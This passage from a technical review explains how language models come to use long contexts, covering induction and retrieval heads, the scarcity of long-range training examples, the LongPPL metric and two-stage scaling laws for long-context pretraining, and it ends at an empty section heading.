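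They also tried lengthening the context gradually. In the main experiments, the model could at first use only the previous 32 tokens, and this limit grew to 8,192 over roughly the first 64 billion of 100 billion training tokens. Compared with using the full length throughout, this improved standard benchmark scores by up to 3.7% and matched or improved results on long inputs. We would expect this improvement if models learn short-range patterns first, because long contexts are of little use to them early in training.

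### Induction heads

A transformer uses earlier text through its attention heads, several of which are in each layer. At each position, a head gives different weights to the preceding tokens and passes on information mostly from those with the highest weights. Some heads, called induction heads, learn to continue repeated text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied when these heads form and how much they contribute to a model's use of context.

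The rule requires two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each token some information about the token before it. The second, called the induction head, attends to a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and raises the probability that the same token comes next. For example, the name "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter* spans several tokens, and a model with induction heads is much better at completing it once it has appeared. The same rule makes the model worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

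Induction heads can also repeat sequences of random tokens. With a copying rule like this, the model does not have to learn a separate correlation for each pair of tokens at each distance, so the rule can be useful even where the correlations in ordinary text are very weak.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much models use context by the difference between their average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. This difference was less than 0.15 nats early in training. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, somewhat earlier in the smallest models, and stayed there. Before the rise, the loss largely stopped improving after the first 50 tokens of context, but afterwards it kept improving further into the text. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss showed a bump.

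Several experiments suggest that induction heads caused the jump. One-layer models, which cannot combine heads from two layers, never made it. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single head could also use the previous token, one-layer models made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier than before. Disabling induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all the benefit of the later context.

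The evidence is weaker for large models. The study included models with up to 13 billion parameters, but the researchers had at most 15 saved checkpoints of each large model and did not disable heads in these models. Other mechanisms that combine heads across layers may form at the same time and account for some of the improvement.

Surprisingly, the gap in loss between the two positions, about 0.4 nats, was nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, and it hardly changed during the rest of training. The larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Models may still get better at using context after 5 billion tokens. The loss at both positions keeps falling, and as Olsson and colleagues point out, reducing it by a further 0.4 nats is probably harder from a lower starting point. The measurement also covers only 500 tokens, about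 a page of text.

Longer contexts may delay the formation of induction heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the time until a head appeared grew with the square of the context length. They used a modified transformer and a minimal task, so this relation might not hold for a full model trained on natural text.

### Retrieval heads

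Finding a fact in a long document also requires copying, but the question may not repeat the words just before the fact. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that do this copying, using needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a sentence in a long text. For each token of the model's answer, they checked which input token each head attended to most. If that token was in the hidden sentence and matched the one the model was writing, they counted the head as having copied it.

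A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies in this way. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% had a score of zero.

Disabling the 50 retrieval heads with the highest scores, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle-test score to below 50. Disabling 50 randomly chosen heads lowered scores much less. Models with some retrieval heads disabled often recovered only part of the hidden sentence, and with more disabled they gave fluent but invented answers. One model wrote that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to go to the beach, although the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park.

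Disabling the heads also made a model worse at tasks other than needle tests, such as answering questions about recent news articles and solving problems when it wrote out its reasoning and had to refer back to earlier steps. It had little effect when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

A fixed list of retrieval heads leaves out many that help only occasionally. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, identified the heads that were copying at each step of an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at a typical step, but 238 were active at some point, so the number of retrieval heads depends on how one counts them. Disabling the heads active at each step harmed retrieval more than disabling an equal number from a fixed list of the highest-scoring heads. This is partly expected, because the researchers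 chose the active heads for copying the token the model was about to write.

#### When retrieval heads form

Most retrieval heads seem to form during ordinary pretraining, before developers train the model on long sequences. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, which has a 4,000-token window, used nearly the same heads as a version extended to 80,000 tokens. The heads' scores in original and modified models had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between unrelated model families.

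Later studies also found that retrieval heads largely persist through long-context continued pretraining. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), 24 of the 30 strongest retrieval heads were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens of this stage, and the list changed even less after that. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) examined models with 600 million parameters after 100 billion tokens of pretraining and again after 8 billion long-context tokens. The models kept all their existing retrieval heads, and the average number rose from four to seven in one design and from five to about six in another.

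Retrieval heads can take a long time to form during pretraining. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) followed OLMo-2 through 45 checkpoints, from 84 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens. The number of retrieval heads stayed at around 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold and levelled off. By then the model had trained on hundreds of times as many tokens as Olsson and colleagues' models needed to form induction heads. The timing comes from a single run and may depend on its data or learning-rate schedule, so the 2-trillion-token threshold may not hold for other models.

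A model can therefore have retrieval heads and still be unable to use them over long distances, so their presence is a limited measure of progress. Long-context training appears mainly to strengthen existing heads, which requires training examples where related pieces of text are far apart.

### The shortage of long-range examples

Training on long sequences gives a model less practice at using distant text than their length suggests. Developers usually fill each sequence with several documents, and many block attention between documents so that the model does not treat unrelated texts as one. The model can then use only the earlier part of the same document to predict a token. Even in a long document, the tokens near the beginning have little text before them.

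Suppose a training set of one million tokens has 500 documents of 1,000 tokens, 40 of 10,000 and one of 100,000. The developer packs them into sequences of 128,000 tokens. A document of n tokens contains n − k tokens with at least k tokens before them, which gives the following totals:

| Earlier text in the same document | Number of tokens | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 tokens | 459,000 | 45.9% |
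| At least 8,000 tokens | 172,000 | 17.2% |
| At least 32,000 tokens | 68,000 | 6.8% |
| At least 64,000 tokens | 36,000 | 3.6% |

If the developer trained on 100 billion tokens of this mixture, only 3.6 billion would train the model to predict from 64,000 or more tokens of earlier text. Doubling the sequence length would not increase that amount, because no document is longer than 100,000 tokens.

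*Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the same imbalance in real training data. In a set of 16,000-token sequences, 72.6% of the training loss came from tokens with less than 4,000 tokens of earlier text in the same document. In the SkyLadder experiments, which used 8,000-token sequences and blocked attention between documents, fewer than 1% of the separate contexts reached the full length.

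#### Distance and effective length

Long documents reduce the shortage of distant token pairs but cannot remove it, because a document of L tokens has only L − i pairs that are i positions apart. Even if every document fills its sequence, only about a quarter of the pairs are at least half the sequence length apart, and about a sixteenth are at least three-quarters of it apart. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted these distances in SlimPajama, a public pretraining dataset, using sequences of 2,048 tokens. Fewer than 20% of pairs were 1,024 or more tokens apart, and fewer than 5% were 1,536 or more apart.

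They then measured how effective context length grew with training. They trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, one in sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other in sequences of about 4,000. Every 10 billion tokens, they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and lengthened it until the model could no longer find at least two of them. Both models began to pass this test after about 50 billion tokens of training and reached an effective length of 1,024 tokens after about 300 billion. The model trained on longer sequences reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion, but the other needed about a trillion.

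The number of times each distance appeared in training explained the difference better than total tokens did. Each model reached an effective length of 1,280 after training on about 100 billion pairs of tokens 1,280 positions apart. This is unusually direct evidence of how training tokens affect effective length, but it comes from only two small models and one easy retrieval task. It suggests that a forecast should count long-range examples separately. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) partly does this, using a law with separate terms for the tokens in the short- and long-context stages.

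#### Changing the practice without changing the text

To test whether the imbalance harms models, Zhu, Li and colleagues changed how much each token counts in the training loss. They gave tokens with long preceding text 15% more weight on average, with the largest increases for the rarest lengths. In the 16,000-token sequences, tokens with at least 4,000 tokens of preceding text then contributed 30.3% of the loss, up from 27.4%. They kept the training text and the number of tokens the same.

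The change improved NoLiMa and RULER scores for all seven models tested, at input lengths both within and beyond the training range. Average scores on ordinary short tests hardly changed. The size of the improvement varied greatly. Within the training range, the RULER score rose from 58.0% to 75.9% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 87.6% to 88.7% for a Qwen model with 7 billion. The experiment is good evidence that two models trained on the same tokens can have different effective lengths because of how the training loss is distributed, but it does not reliably predict the gain for a new model.

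An and colleagues improved long-range retrieval without further training. Most current models encode the distance between two tokens, and the largest distances occur least often in training. Their method, STRING, replaces these large distances with smaller, more common ones when the model reads an input, while keeping the true distances between neighbouring tokens. It raised scores on a four-needle test by an average of 18 points across seven models, and raised the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B by more than 10 points on broader long-context benchmarks. These models could evidently already retrieve the information, but had been trained too little on the largest distances to do so reliably.

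## Why can average loss and simple retrieval tests mislead?

Average loss is a poor measure of long-context ability because very few tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on anything far back. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* measured the share of such tokens in 10,000 government reports, each cut to about 32,000 tokens. Of the 327.5 million tokens, 4.66 million (1.42%) were easy to predict from all the preceding text but much harder to predict from only the last 4,096 tokens. The median report had 330 such tokens, and one had only six.

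### The arithmetic of dilution

If *f* is the share of tokens that depend strongly on distant text, the average loss is

L = *f* × L_distant + (1 − *f*) × L_other.

With *f* = 0.0142, a fall of one nat in L_distant lowers the average loss by 0.0142 nats. That is less than the difference of roughly 0.02 nats that Kaplan and colleagues found between otherwise identical runs.

Suppose training raises the probability that a model gives these tokens from 5% to 61%. Its loss on them falls from 3.0 to 0.5 nats, so it has gone from mostly missing the distant information to mostly using it, but its average loss falls by only 0.036 nats. A model that learned nothing about distant text could get the same drop by improving its predictions of all the other tokens by about 0.036 nats.

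The average can therefore rank two models the wrong way round:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the 1.42% of tokens | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Loss on all other tokens | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Average loss | 1.979 | 1.965 |
| Perplexity on the 1.42% | 1.6 | 20.1 |

Model B has the lower average loss, although it is nearly useless at predicting the tokens that need distant text.

The 1.42% figure depends on the kind of text and on the definition of "much harder", which here means a loss at least 2 nats higher. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) counted improvements of any size. In almost all its tests, doubling the available text made more than 40% of tokens at least slightly easier to predict. So average loss falls as the context grows, but much of the fall comes from small improvements on many tokens. A model could probably get some of these from the document's topic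 and vocabulary, without being able to find a particular fact in it.

On short texts, models with lower perplexity consistently do better on tasks, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), but several studies found no such relation on long texts. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), for example, Llama 2 had about the same perplexity as models built for long inputs, despite its window of only 4,096 tokens. The researchers think this is because perplexity mainly reflects how well a model uses nearby text.

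Repairing a model's position encoding can also greatly improve its perplexity. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports that Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of over 100 on arithmetic problems 8,192 tokens long, twice its training length. Position interpolation, which squeezes the position numbers of a long input into the range used in training, cut this to 4.39. The paper warns that the lower perplexity does not necessarily mean the model can reason over the longer input.

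### LongPPL

One remedy is to average the loss only over the tokens that need distant text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, first tried this on LongEval, a test in which the model must report the number in a named line of a long list. The expected answer repeats the question's wording before giving the number, so the model needs the distant line only for the number. In both models they tested, accuracy was closely related to perplexity on the number but almost unrelated to perplexity on the rest of the answer.

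Ordinary text has no marked answers, so the researchers use a strong reference model to find the relevant tokens, which they call key tokens. Their measure, LongPPL, works as follows:

1. The reference model computes two losses for each token: ℓ_full, using all the preceding text, and ℓ_local, using only about the last 4,096 tokens.
2. A token counts as a key token if ℓ_full < 2 and ℓ_local − ℓ_full > 2.
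3. The tested model reads the full text. LongPPL is the exponential of its average loss on the key tokens.

The first condition means that the reference model gives the token a probability above 13.5% when it has the full text. The second means that this probability is more than 7.4 times what it would be with the local text alone. Three invented tokens show how the conditions work:

| Probability with full text | Probability with local text | ℓ_full | ℓ_local − ℓ_full | Key token? |
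|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 3.40 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.12 | No: nearby text is enough |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 3.00 | 3.22 | No: hard even with the full text |

Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports and compared it with scores on three benchmarks at up to 32,000 tokens. LongBench consists mainly of realistic tasks, such as summarising documents and answering questions about them, while LongEval and RULER are synthetic. A perfect measure would have a correlation of −1 with benchmark scores, since a lower perplexity should go with a higher score.

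| | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

The model Yarn-7B, for example, had the third-lowest ordinary perplexity of the nine but the highest LongPPL.

Nine models is a small sample, so the standard 95% confidence interval for the LongEval correlation is wide, from about −0.43 to −0.97. The models also come from families with different tokenizers, so their ordinary perplexities are not strictly comparable, which may partly explain the poor correlation in the first row.

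#### Dependence on the reference model

The main results use Qwen2 72B as the reference model. With Mistral Large 2 as the reference instead, Qwen2 7B rose from fifth place to second and Mistral 7B fell from third to sixth, so a reference model does not simply rank models from its own family higher. LongPPL's correlation with benchmarks stayed strong with either reference, and with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but its values changed. Yarn-7B's LongPPL was 3.67, 4.82 or 3.09, depending on the reference. Two LongPPL figures are comparable only if they use the same reference model, test text and thresholds.

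LongPPL needs a separate reference model to choose the key tokens. When each of the nine models chose its own, eight scored between 1.64 and 1.75 on LongPPL, which no longer separated good models from bad ones. This is unsurprising, because the first condition then selects tokens that the model already predicts well. But without that condition, LongPPL had hardly any correlation with the benchmark, because many of the selected tokens were hard to predict with any amount of context.

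The choice of reference model also limits which abilities LongPPL can measure. LongPPL leaves out a token if only a model better than the reference could connect it to something 30,000 tokens earlier. With an 8-billion-parameter reference, LongPPL is a reasonable way to track small models during training, but it may not distinguish between the strongest current models.

LongPPL is not always a better measure than perplexity. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used both measures with Gemma 3 4B to compare ways of writing out short chains of reasoning. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62, probably because the chains were too short for distant text to matter.

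#### Dilution in training

Training minimises the same average loss, so dilution also weakens the training signal from distant text. Fang and colleagues weighted each token's loss by its probability with full context divided by its probability with local context, capped at five. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on books in 32,000-token sequences, with and without the weights. After 200 steps, the weighted version scored 46% on LongEval and 49.7 on RULER, while the unweighted version scored 24% and 42.7.

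The gains varied with the setup. With scientific papers instead of books, the LongEval score rose by only two points, and with another position encoding, the RULER score rose by less than one. The weights also require extra computation at each step. But in most settings the weighted model beat an ordinary one trained for twice as many steps, so one could not have predicted which was better from the number of training tokens alone.

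### Equal loss, unequal retrieval

When models come from different developers, differences in tokenizer or training data could have caused the mismatch between loss and ability. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) removed these differences in *Cracks in the Foundation* by training 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with the same tokenizer, on the same data in the same order. Each model trained on 140 billion tokens, then on 10 billion more in sequences of 64,000 tokens. The models differed in the length of their pretraining sequences and in architectural details, all taken from published Llama, Qwen and Olmo models.

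Their scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 44.7 to 67.7 on RULER and from 29.9 to 56.4 on HELMET, a benchmark that includes question answering and sorting documents by relevance. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in HELMET scores each earlier measurement could explain:

| Measurement | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Training loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
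| Training loss at the end of long-context training | 0.06 |
| Perplexity on WikiText, the best of 11 test texts | 0.39 |
| Average of 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| HELMET at 8,000 tokens, before long-context training | 0.32 |
| Number of four harmful design choices present | 0.67 |

Loss during the long-context stage was the worst predictor in the table, even though its sequences were twice as long as the test inputs. Perplexity on academic text and code, where one might expect distant text to matter most, explained at most 20%. Counting how many of four design choices a model had was far more informative. One of the four was sliding-window attention, which restricts some layers to nearby tokens.

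The low R² values are partly a result of the study's design. The models were so similar that their losses and short benchmark scores hardly varied, so these measures could explain little of the variation in long-context scores. Loss would probably predict those scores better across models of very different sizes. But developers often have to choose between similar designs, and here the losses barely reflected differences of more than 20 points. LongPPL closely tracked both RULER and HELMET scores in these models, which is better evidence for it than the original nine-model comparison.

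#### The width of attention heads

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* reports a similar mismatch when only the head dimension changes. An attention head compares tokens using lists of numbers, and the head dimension is the length of these lists. The researchers kept the total size of the attention layers fixed and divided it into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. In the smaller models, each layer with access to the whole input had 16 heads of dimension 128, eight of 256 or four of 512. The researchers trained every model on 100 billion tokens in short sequences and 8 billion in sequences of 262,144 tokens. The RULER score is an average over 13 tasks and seven input lengths, from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

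| Parameters | Head dimension | Loss after pretraining | Loss after long-context training | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 128 | 1.908 | 1.911 | 31.3 |
| 0.6 billion | 256 | 1.908 | 1.888 | 35.5 |
| 0.6 billion | 512 | 1.913 | 1.912 | 41.2 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 1.705 | 1.677 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 256 | 1.704 | 1.673 | 36.7 |
| 3 billion | 512 | 1.700 | 1.665 | 50.9 |

Among the larger models, the one with the widest heads scored 15 points higher on RULER than the one with the narrowest, but its final loss was only 0.012 nats lower. Among the smaller models, the one with the best RULER score had the highest loss at both stages, though by a tiny margin. Short benchmarks would not have revealed the difference either, since the three larger models averaged between 48.6% and 50.5% on eight of them after fine-tuning.

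The size of the advantage is uncertain. Each figure for the smaller models is an average of three runs, which scored 25.5, 28.2 and 40.1 on RULER with the narrowest heads and 35.6, 40.8 and 47.3 with the widest. The two ranges overlap, and the researchers trained each larger model only once. But the spread is also evidence that loss can mislead. The three runs with the narrowest heads had the same design and number of training tokens, yet their scores differed by almost 15 points while their final losses had a standard deviation of only 0.009 nats.

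In another experiment, the researchers froze the main attention parameters of the smaller models during the long-context stage and trained only the rest. For all three designs, the average final loss was 0.01 to 0.03 nats lower than with full training, but the RULER score was about two points lower. The loss differences are within the variation between runs, so freezing may not reduce loss, but a developer comparing the loss curves would still have had no reason to prefer full training.

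The designs differ more clearly in how much of the model is used for retrieval. Whatever the head width, the smaller models averaged between six and eight retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier text. These made up about 7% of the heads with access to the whole input in the models with the narrowest heads, and about 26% in those with the widest. Wider heads also have more parameters, so retrieval heads held a larger share of the attention parameters in the models that used them. This is a plausible reason for the better scores, but the experiment does not establish it as the cause.

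### When a needle test stops improving

Simple retrieval tests directly measure the use of distant text, so dilution does not affect them, but models soon reach the maximum score. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, published by Tencent researchers in April 2026, tracked this in Hunyuan-A13B, a commercial model with 80 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion for each token. To extend the model's window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the researchers trained it on 200 billion more tokens. Three-quarters of the data consisted of documents longer than 32,000 tokens, mostly web pages, books, scientific papers and code.

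On an ordinary needle-in-a-haystack test, the model came close to the maximum score after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100% after 50 billion. The researchers then scored the test differently, by giving the model the long text, the question and the correct answer, and calculating its perplexity on the answer. The perplexity kept falling until about 150 billion tokens. They call the early plateau in the ordinary score "deceptive saturation".

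The two results are compatible because a model that always writes its most probable token only has to rank the correct token first to answer correctly. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.6, it scores 100% and has a perplexity of 1.67. Raising the probability to 0.95 lowers the perplexity to 1.05 but doesn't change the score.

Answer perplexity also showed where in the input retrieval was weaker. Early in training, it was especially high when the hidden sentence lay 30% to 80% of the way through an input of 16,000 tokens or more. In a separate test, the researchers added irrelevant text before the hidden sentence while keeping its distance from the question fixed. The added text raised perplexity at first but made little difference after more training.

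The researchers checked these measures against broader abilities by briefly fine-tuning the model at several points in training and testing it on inputs of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. They used MRCR, the question-answering part of RULER, and LongBio, which tests whether a model can find and understand facts in collections of biographies. The RULER score rose from 68.7 to a peak of 79.4 at 100 billion training tokens, while gains on the other two shrank after 50 billion.

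Using each measure to decide when to stop training would have led to a different stopping point. The needle score levelled off by 50 billion tokens, RULER peaked at 100 billion and answer perplexity levelled off at 150 billion. Ordinary perplexity on 64,000-token samples kept falling by about the same amount with each doubling of the long-context tokens, though this cannot continue forever because perplexity cannot go below 1.

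The researchers conclude that a model of this kind needs more than 150 billion tokens. Their benchmark results support only the weaker claim that 20 billion was too few. RULER scores had already peaked at 100 billion. Answer perplexity kept falling after that, but a very sensitive measure can keep improving after the ability people care about has stopped improving, so the later fall may have brought little practical benefit.

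#### Correlations with benchmark scores

The same checkpoints gave the following correlations with the scores after fine-tuning:

| Measure before fine-tuning | RULER | MRCR | LongBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle score | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Answer perplexity | −0.91 | −0.92 | −0.63 |
| Number of retrieval heads | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Average retrieval score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The last row is the average retrieval score of the heads that already counted as retrieval heads at the start. Both their scores and the number of retrieval heads rose during training. The researchers recommend monitoring progress with these measurements, which take little compute because they need no fine-tuning.

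The correlations are weak evidence for choosing one measure over another. The published p-values correspond to only six checkpoints, and none of the correlations with LongBio is statistically significant. For the correlations with RULER, the standard 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.14 to 0.98 for the needle score and from −0.38 to −0.99 for answer perplexity, which is too wide to establish that answer perplexity is the better guide.

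The checkpoints also come from one training run, in which nearly everything improved over time, so two quantities can be correlated even if neither affects the other. The number of training tokens, for example, would probably correlate with the benchmark scores. A stronger test would compare different models after the same amount of training, as Bertsch's group did. In their models, retrieval-head scores were very low and hardly differed between good and bad designs, perhaps because the models were too weak for the measurement to work.

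## Can long-context performance be predicted from a token budget?

Researchers can predict LongPPL, one measure of long-context performance, from the number of training tokens, at least for small models. LongPPL is a model's perplexity on tokens that are hard to predict without distant text. The first scaling laws for long-context performance appeared in 2025 and 2026, and none of them gives a model's effective context length.

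### A law for two stages of training

The most complete of these laws comes from *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, published in October 2026:

log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^β_s + B_l/D_l^β_l + C.

N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding table. D_s is the number of tokens in ordinary pretraining on short sequences, and D_l is the number in long-context continued pretraining. The logarithm of LongPPL is the average loss on the selected tokens, so this formula is the Chinchilla law with the data term split in two. C takes the place of the irreducible loss, but the researchers allowed it to be negative.

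The researchers trained models of five sizes, with 31 million to 821 million parameters outside the embedding table. Each model trained first on sequences of 4,096 tokens, at 90 to 450 tokens per parameter, and then on sequences of 32,768 tokens, at 10 to 50 tokens per parameter. The researchers ran all 25 combinations of five short-sequence budgets and five long-sequence budgets for each of the four smaller sizes, and nine combinations for the largest, for a total of 109 configurations. Because they varied the two budgets independently, they could separate the effects of each.

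D_l counts every token in the long-context stage, including those with little text before them. In this stage, 52.6% of the text came from documents shorter than 16,000 tokens, and only 34.9% came from documents of 32,000 tokens or more. A developer using a higher share of long documents would probably get different constants.

The researchers tested the law on model sizes they had left out of the fit. They predicted results for the 245-million-parameter model from the three smaller models, and for the 821-million-parameter model from the four smaller ones. The errors below are percentages of log(LongPPL).

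| Held-out model | Learning rate in the long-context stage | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 million | Falling | 0.966 | 1.43% |
| 821 million | Falling | 0.952 | 1.71% |
| 245 million | Constant | 0.975 | 1.08% |
| 821 million | Constant | 0.972 | 0.66% |

A falling learning rate requires a separate run for each value of D_l, while a single run at a constant rate gives a measurement at every D_l. The developer can also extend the constant-rate run at any time. However, its individual checkpoints fluctuate and have a higher LongPPL. The researchers averaged the parameters of the four most recent checkpoints before each test, but continued training from the latest checkpoint rather than the average. They call this Constant-Last4. On the 245-million-parameter model, its results closely matched those of separate runs with a falling rate.

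The last row of the table is the hardest test. The largest model trained on up to 98.7 billion long-context tokens, eight times as many as any model in the fit. The researchers measured it at 24 points during training, but these all come from one run, so they are not independent tests of the law.

#### A worked example

The Constant-Last4 fit to the four smaller sizes gives

log(LongPPL) = 108.446/N^0.24435 + 228.854/D_s^0.23134 + 52.142/D_l^0.22534 − 0.6138.

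The largest model has 821 million parameters and was trained on 370 billion short-context tokens. The table gives the law's predictions for it near the start and at the end of the long-context run.

| | D_l = 8.2 billion | D_l = 98.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter term | 0.7194 | 0.7194 |
| Short-context term | 0.4824 | 0.4824 |
| Long-context term | 0.3040 | 0.1737 |
| C | −0.6138 | −0.6138 |
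| log(LongPPL) | 0.8920 | 0.7617 |
| LongPPL | 2.44 | 2.14 |

Training on twelve times as many long-context tokens lowers the loss on the selected tokens by 0.13 nats. This raises the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct token from 41% to 47%. Doubling the training tokens to 197 billion would lower the loss by only another 0.025 nats.

The law's constants also give an average LongPPL of 2.238 over the 24 points of the run, close to the measured average of 2.241.

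A developer who already has a model doesn't need the whole law. With N and D_s fixed, their terms merge with C into a single constant, which leaves

log(LongPPL) = B_l/D_l^β_l + C′.

The researchers fitted this shorter equation to early parts of the largest model's run, the shortest ending at about 16 billion tokens, and extrapolated to 98.7 billion. Even fitting to the shortest part gave a reasonable estimate of the rest. This method takes far less compute than training a grid of small models, but it can begin only after the long-context stage has started.

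#### Why the total number of tokens is not enough

A simpler law that uses only the total, D_s + D_l, predicted the largest model's constant-rate run with an average error of 4.02%, six times that of the two-stage law. In the example above, the long-context tokens increase twelvefold, but the total, which is the only data quantity in the simpler law, increases by just 24%, from 378 billion to 469 billion.

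Counting each short-context token as a fixed fraction of a long-context token reduced the error to 1.49%, still more than twice that of the two-stage law. The fitted constants suggest that a fixed fraction doesn't work because the relative effect of the two kinds of token changes as long-context training continues. After 8.2 billion long-context tokens, one more lowers the predicted LongPPL by the same amount as 28 more short-context tokens. After 98.7 billion, it has the same effect as only about 1.3 short-context tokens.

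The researchers also tried several laws in which parameters and the two kinds of token interact, including versions of the Skaling law. None was consistently better than simple addition. In the Skaling versions, the exponent k rose to 2, the highest value allowed. A value above 1 would mean that extra tokens help larger models less. Videau and colleagues found the opposite for average loss, with values of k below 1. The versions with k = 2 mostly predicted the held-out models worse, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from the high exponent.

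The researchers compared ten equations on the same held-out models. Every equation fitted its training data well, with an R² above 0.96, so only the held-out results could distinguish them. But picking the best of ten makes that equation's held-out accuracy look slightly better than it would be on a new model. The case for separating the two kinds of token is still strong, because the two-stage law beat all three pooled versions in all four tests.

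### The negative constant

A loss cannot be negative, so a correct law could not have a negative limit. Yet the limit, C, was between −0.60 and −0.82 in all four fits. When the researchers required C to be zero or more, the fitting program set it to zero, and the average error for the largest model rose to 9% with a falling learning rate and 11% with a constant one. A negative C therefore improves predictions over the measured range.

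The researchers therefore describe the equation as an empirical law for a finite range. They calculate that, for a 10-billion-parameter model trained on equal amounts of short- and long-context text, the Constant-Last4 law predicts zero loss at 29.5 trillion tokens per stage, far more than they used.

For larger models, the law predicts a negative loss at token budgets that developers already use. If we enter the size of Llama 3.1 405B, its 15 trillion training tokens as short-context tokens, and an additional 100 billion long-context tokens, the law gives a loss of −0.08 nats and a LongPPL of 0.93. The constants come from other models with a different tokenizer and training data, so they would not apply exactly to Llama, but a negative loss is impossible with any data.

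Under this law, any model with more than about 1.6 billion parameters would reach a negative loss if trained on enough text, because its parameter term is smaller than 0.614. The largest model in the study is about half that size. The law is therefore well supported for models with several hundred million parameters, but it would need refitting before it could be used for the largest language models.

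The individual constants are also uncertain. Adding the fourth model size to the falling-rate fit changed B_s from 262 to 187 and C from −0.60 to −0.82. The researchers had to restrict the two token exponents to get a stable fit, so a developer should use the constants only as a set.

### From LongPPL to tasks

A fall in LongPPL from 2.44 to 2.14 does not show what the model has learned to do. The researchers therefore tested the largest model on RULER at 32,000 tokens, with 500 examples of each of the 13 tasks. Its average score rose over the run with no clear plateau, mainly because of a few retrieval tasks of medium difficulty:

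| Task | Score after 4.1 billion long-context tokens | Score after 98.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query: find several separate facts | 18.75 | 45.00 |
| Multi-value: find every value listed under one name | 10.20 | 28.75 |
| Multi-key, second level: find one fact among many decoys | 51.20 | 71.20 |

Scores on the easiest needle test were at their maximum from the start. Scores stayed near the minimum on the hardest multi-key test, on variable tracking, and on a task that asks for the most common words. Scores on the two question-answering tasks rose and fell with no steady trend.

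The same smooth fall in LongPPL therefore accompanied a full score on one task, a large gain on another and almost no progress on a third. To forecast a task score, a developer would need a second curve relating LongPPL to that score, just as with ordinary loss, which the paper does not provide. Such a curve would be hard to fit for variable tracking because every measurement lies on the flat part.

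The law also doesn't predict an effective context length. It has no term for input length, and all its measurements come from documents cut to 32,768 tokens. By RULER's usual pass mark of 85.6%, the model's effective length was below 32,000 tokens throughout the run, because scores on three of the 13 tasks never rose far above zero. The multi-query score more than doubled, but with a pass mark of 80%, the effective length on that task would also have stayed below 32,000. We would need similar measurements at several input lengths to know how much the effective length grew.

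#### How much of the gain comes from distant text?

LongPPL can fall because a model has become better at prediction in general, without using distant text better. To check for this, the researchers also computed ShortPPL, the perplexity on tokens in the same reports that the reference model predicted better with only nearby text. In relative terms, LongPPL was improving 3.35 times as fast as ShortPPL early in the long-context run, but only 2.22 times as fast by the end. Better use of distant text probably explains much of the fall in LongPPL, but general improvement seems to account for a growing share.

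#### Later stages of training

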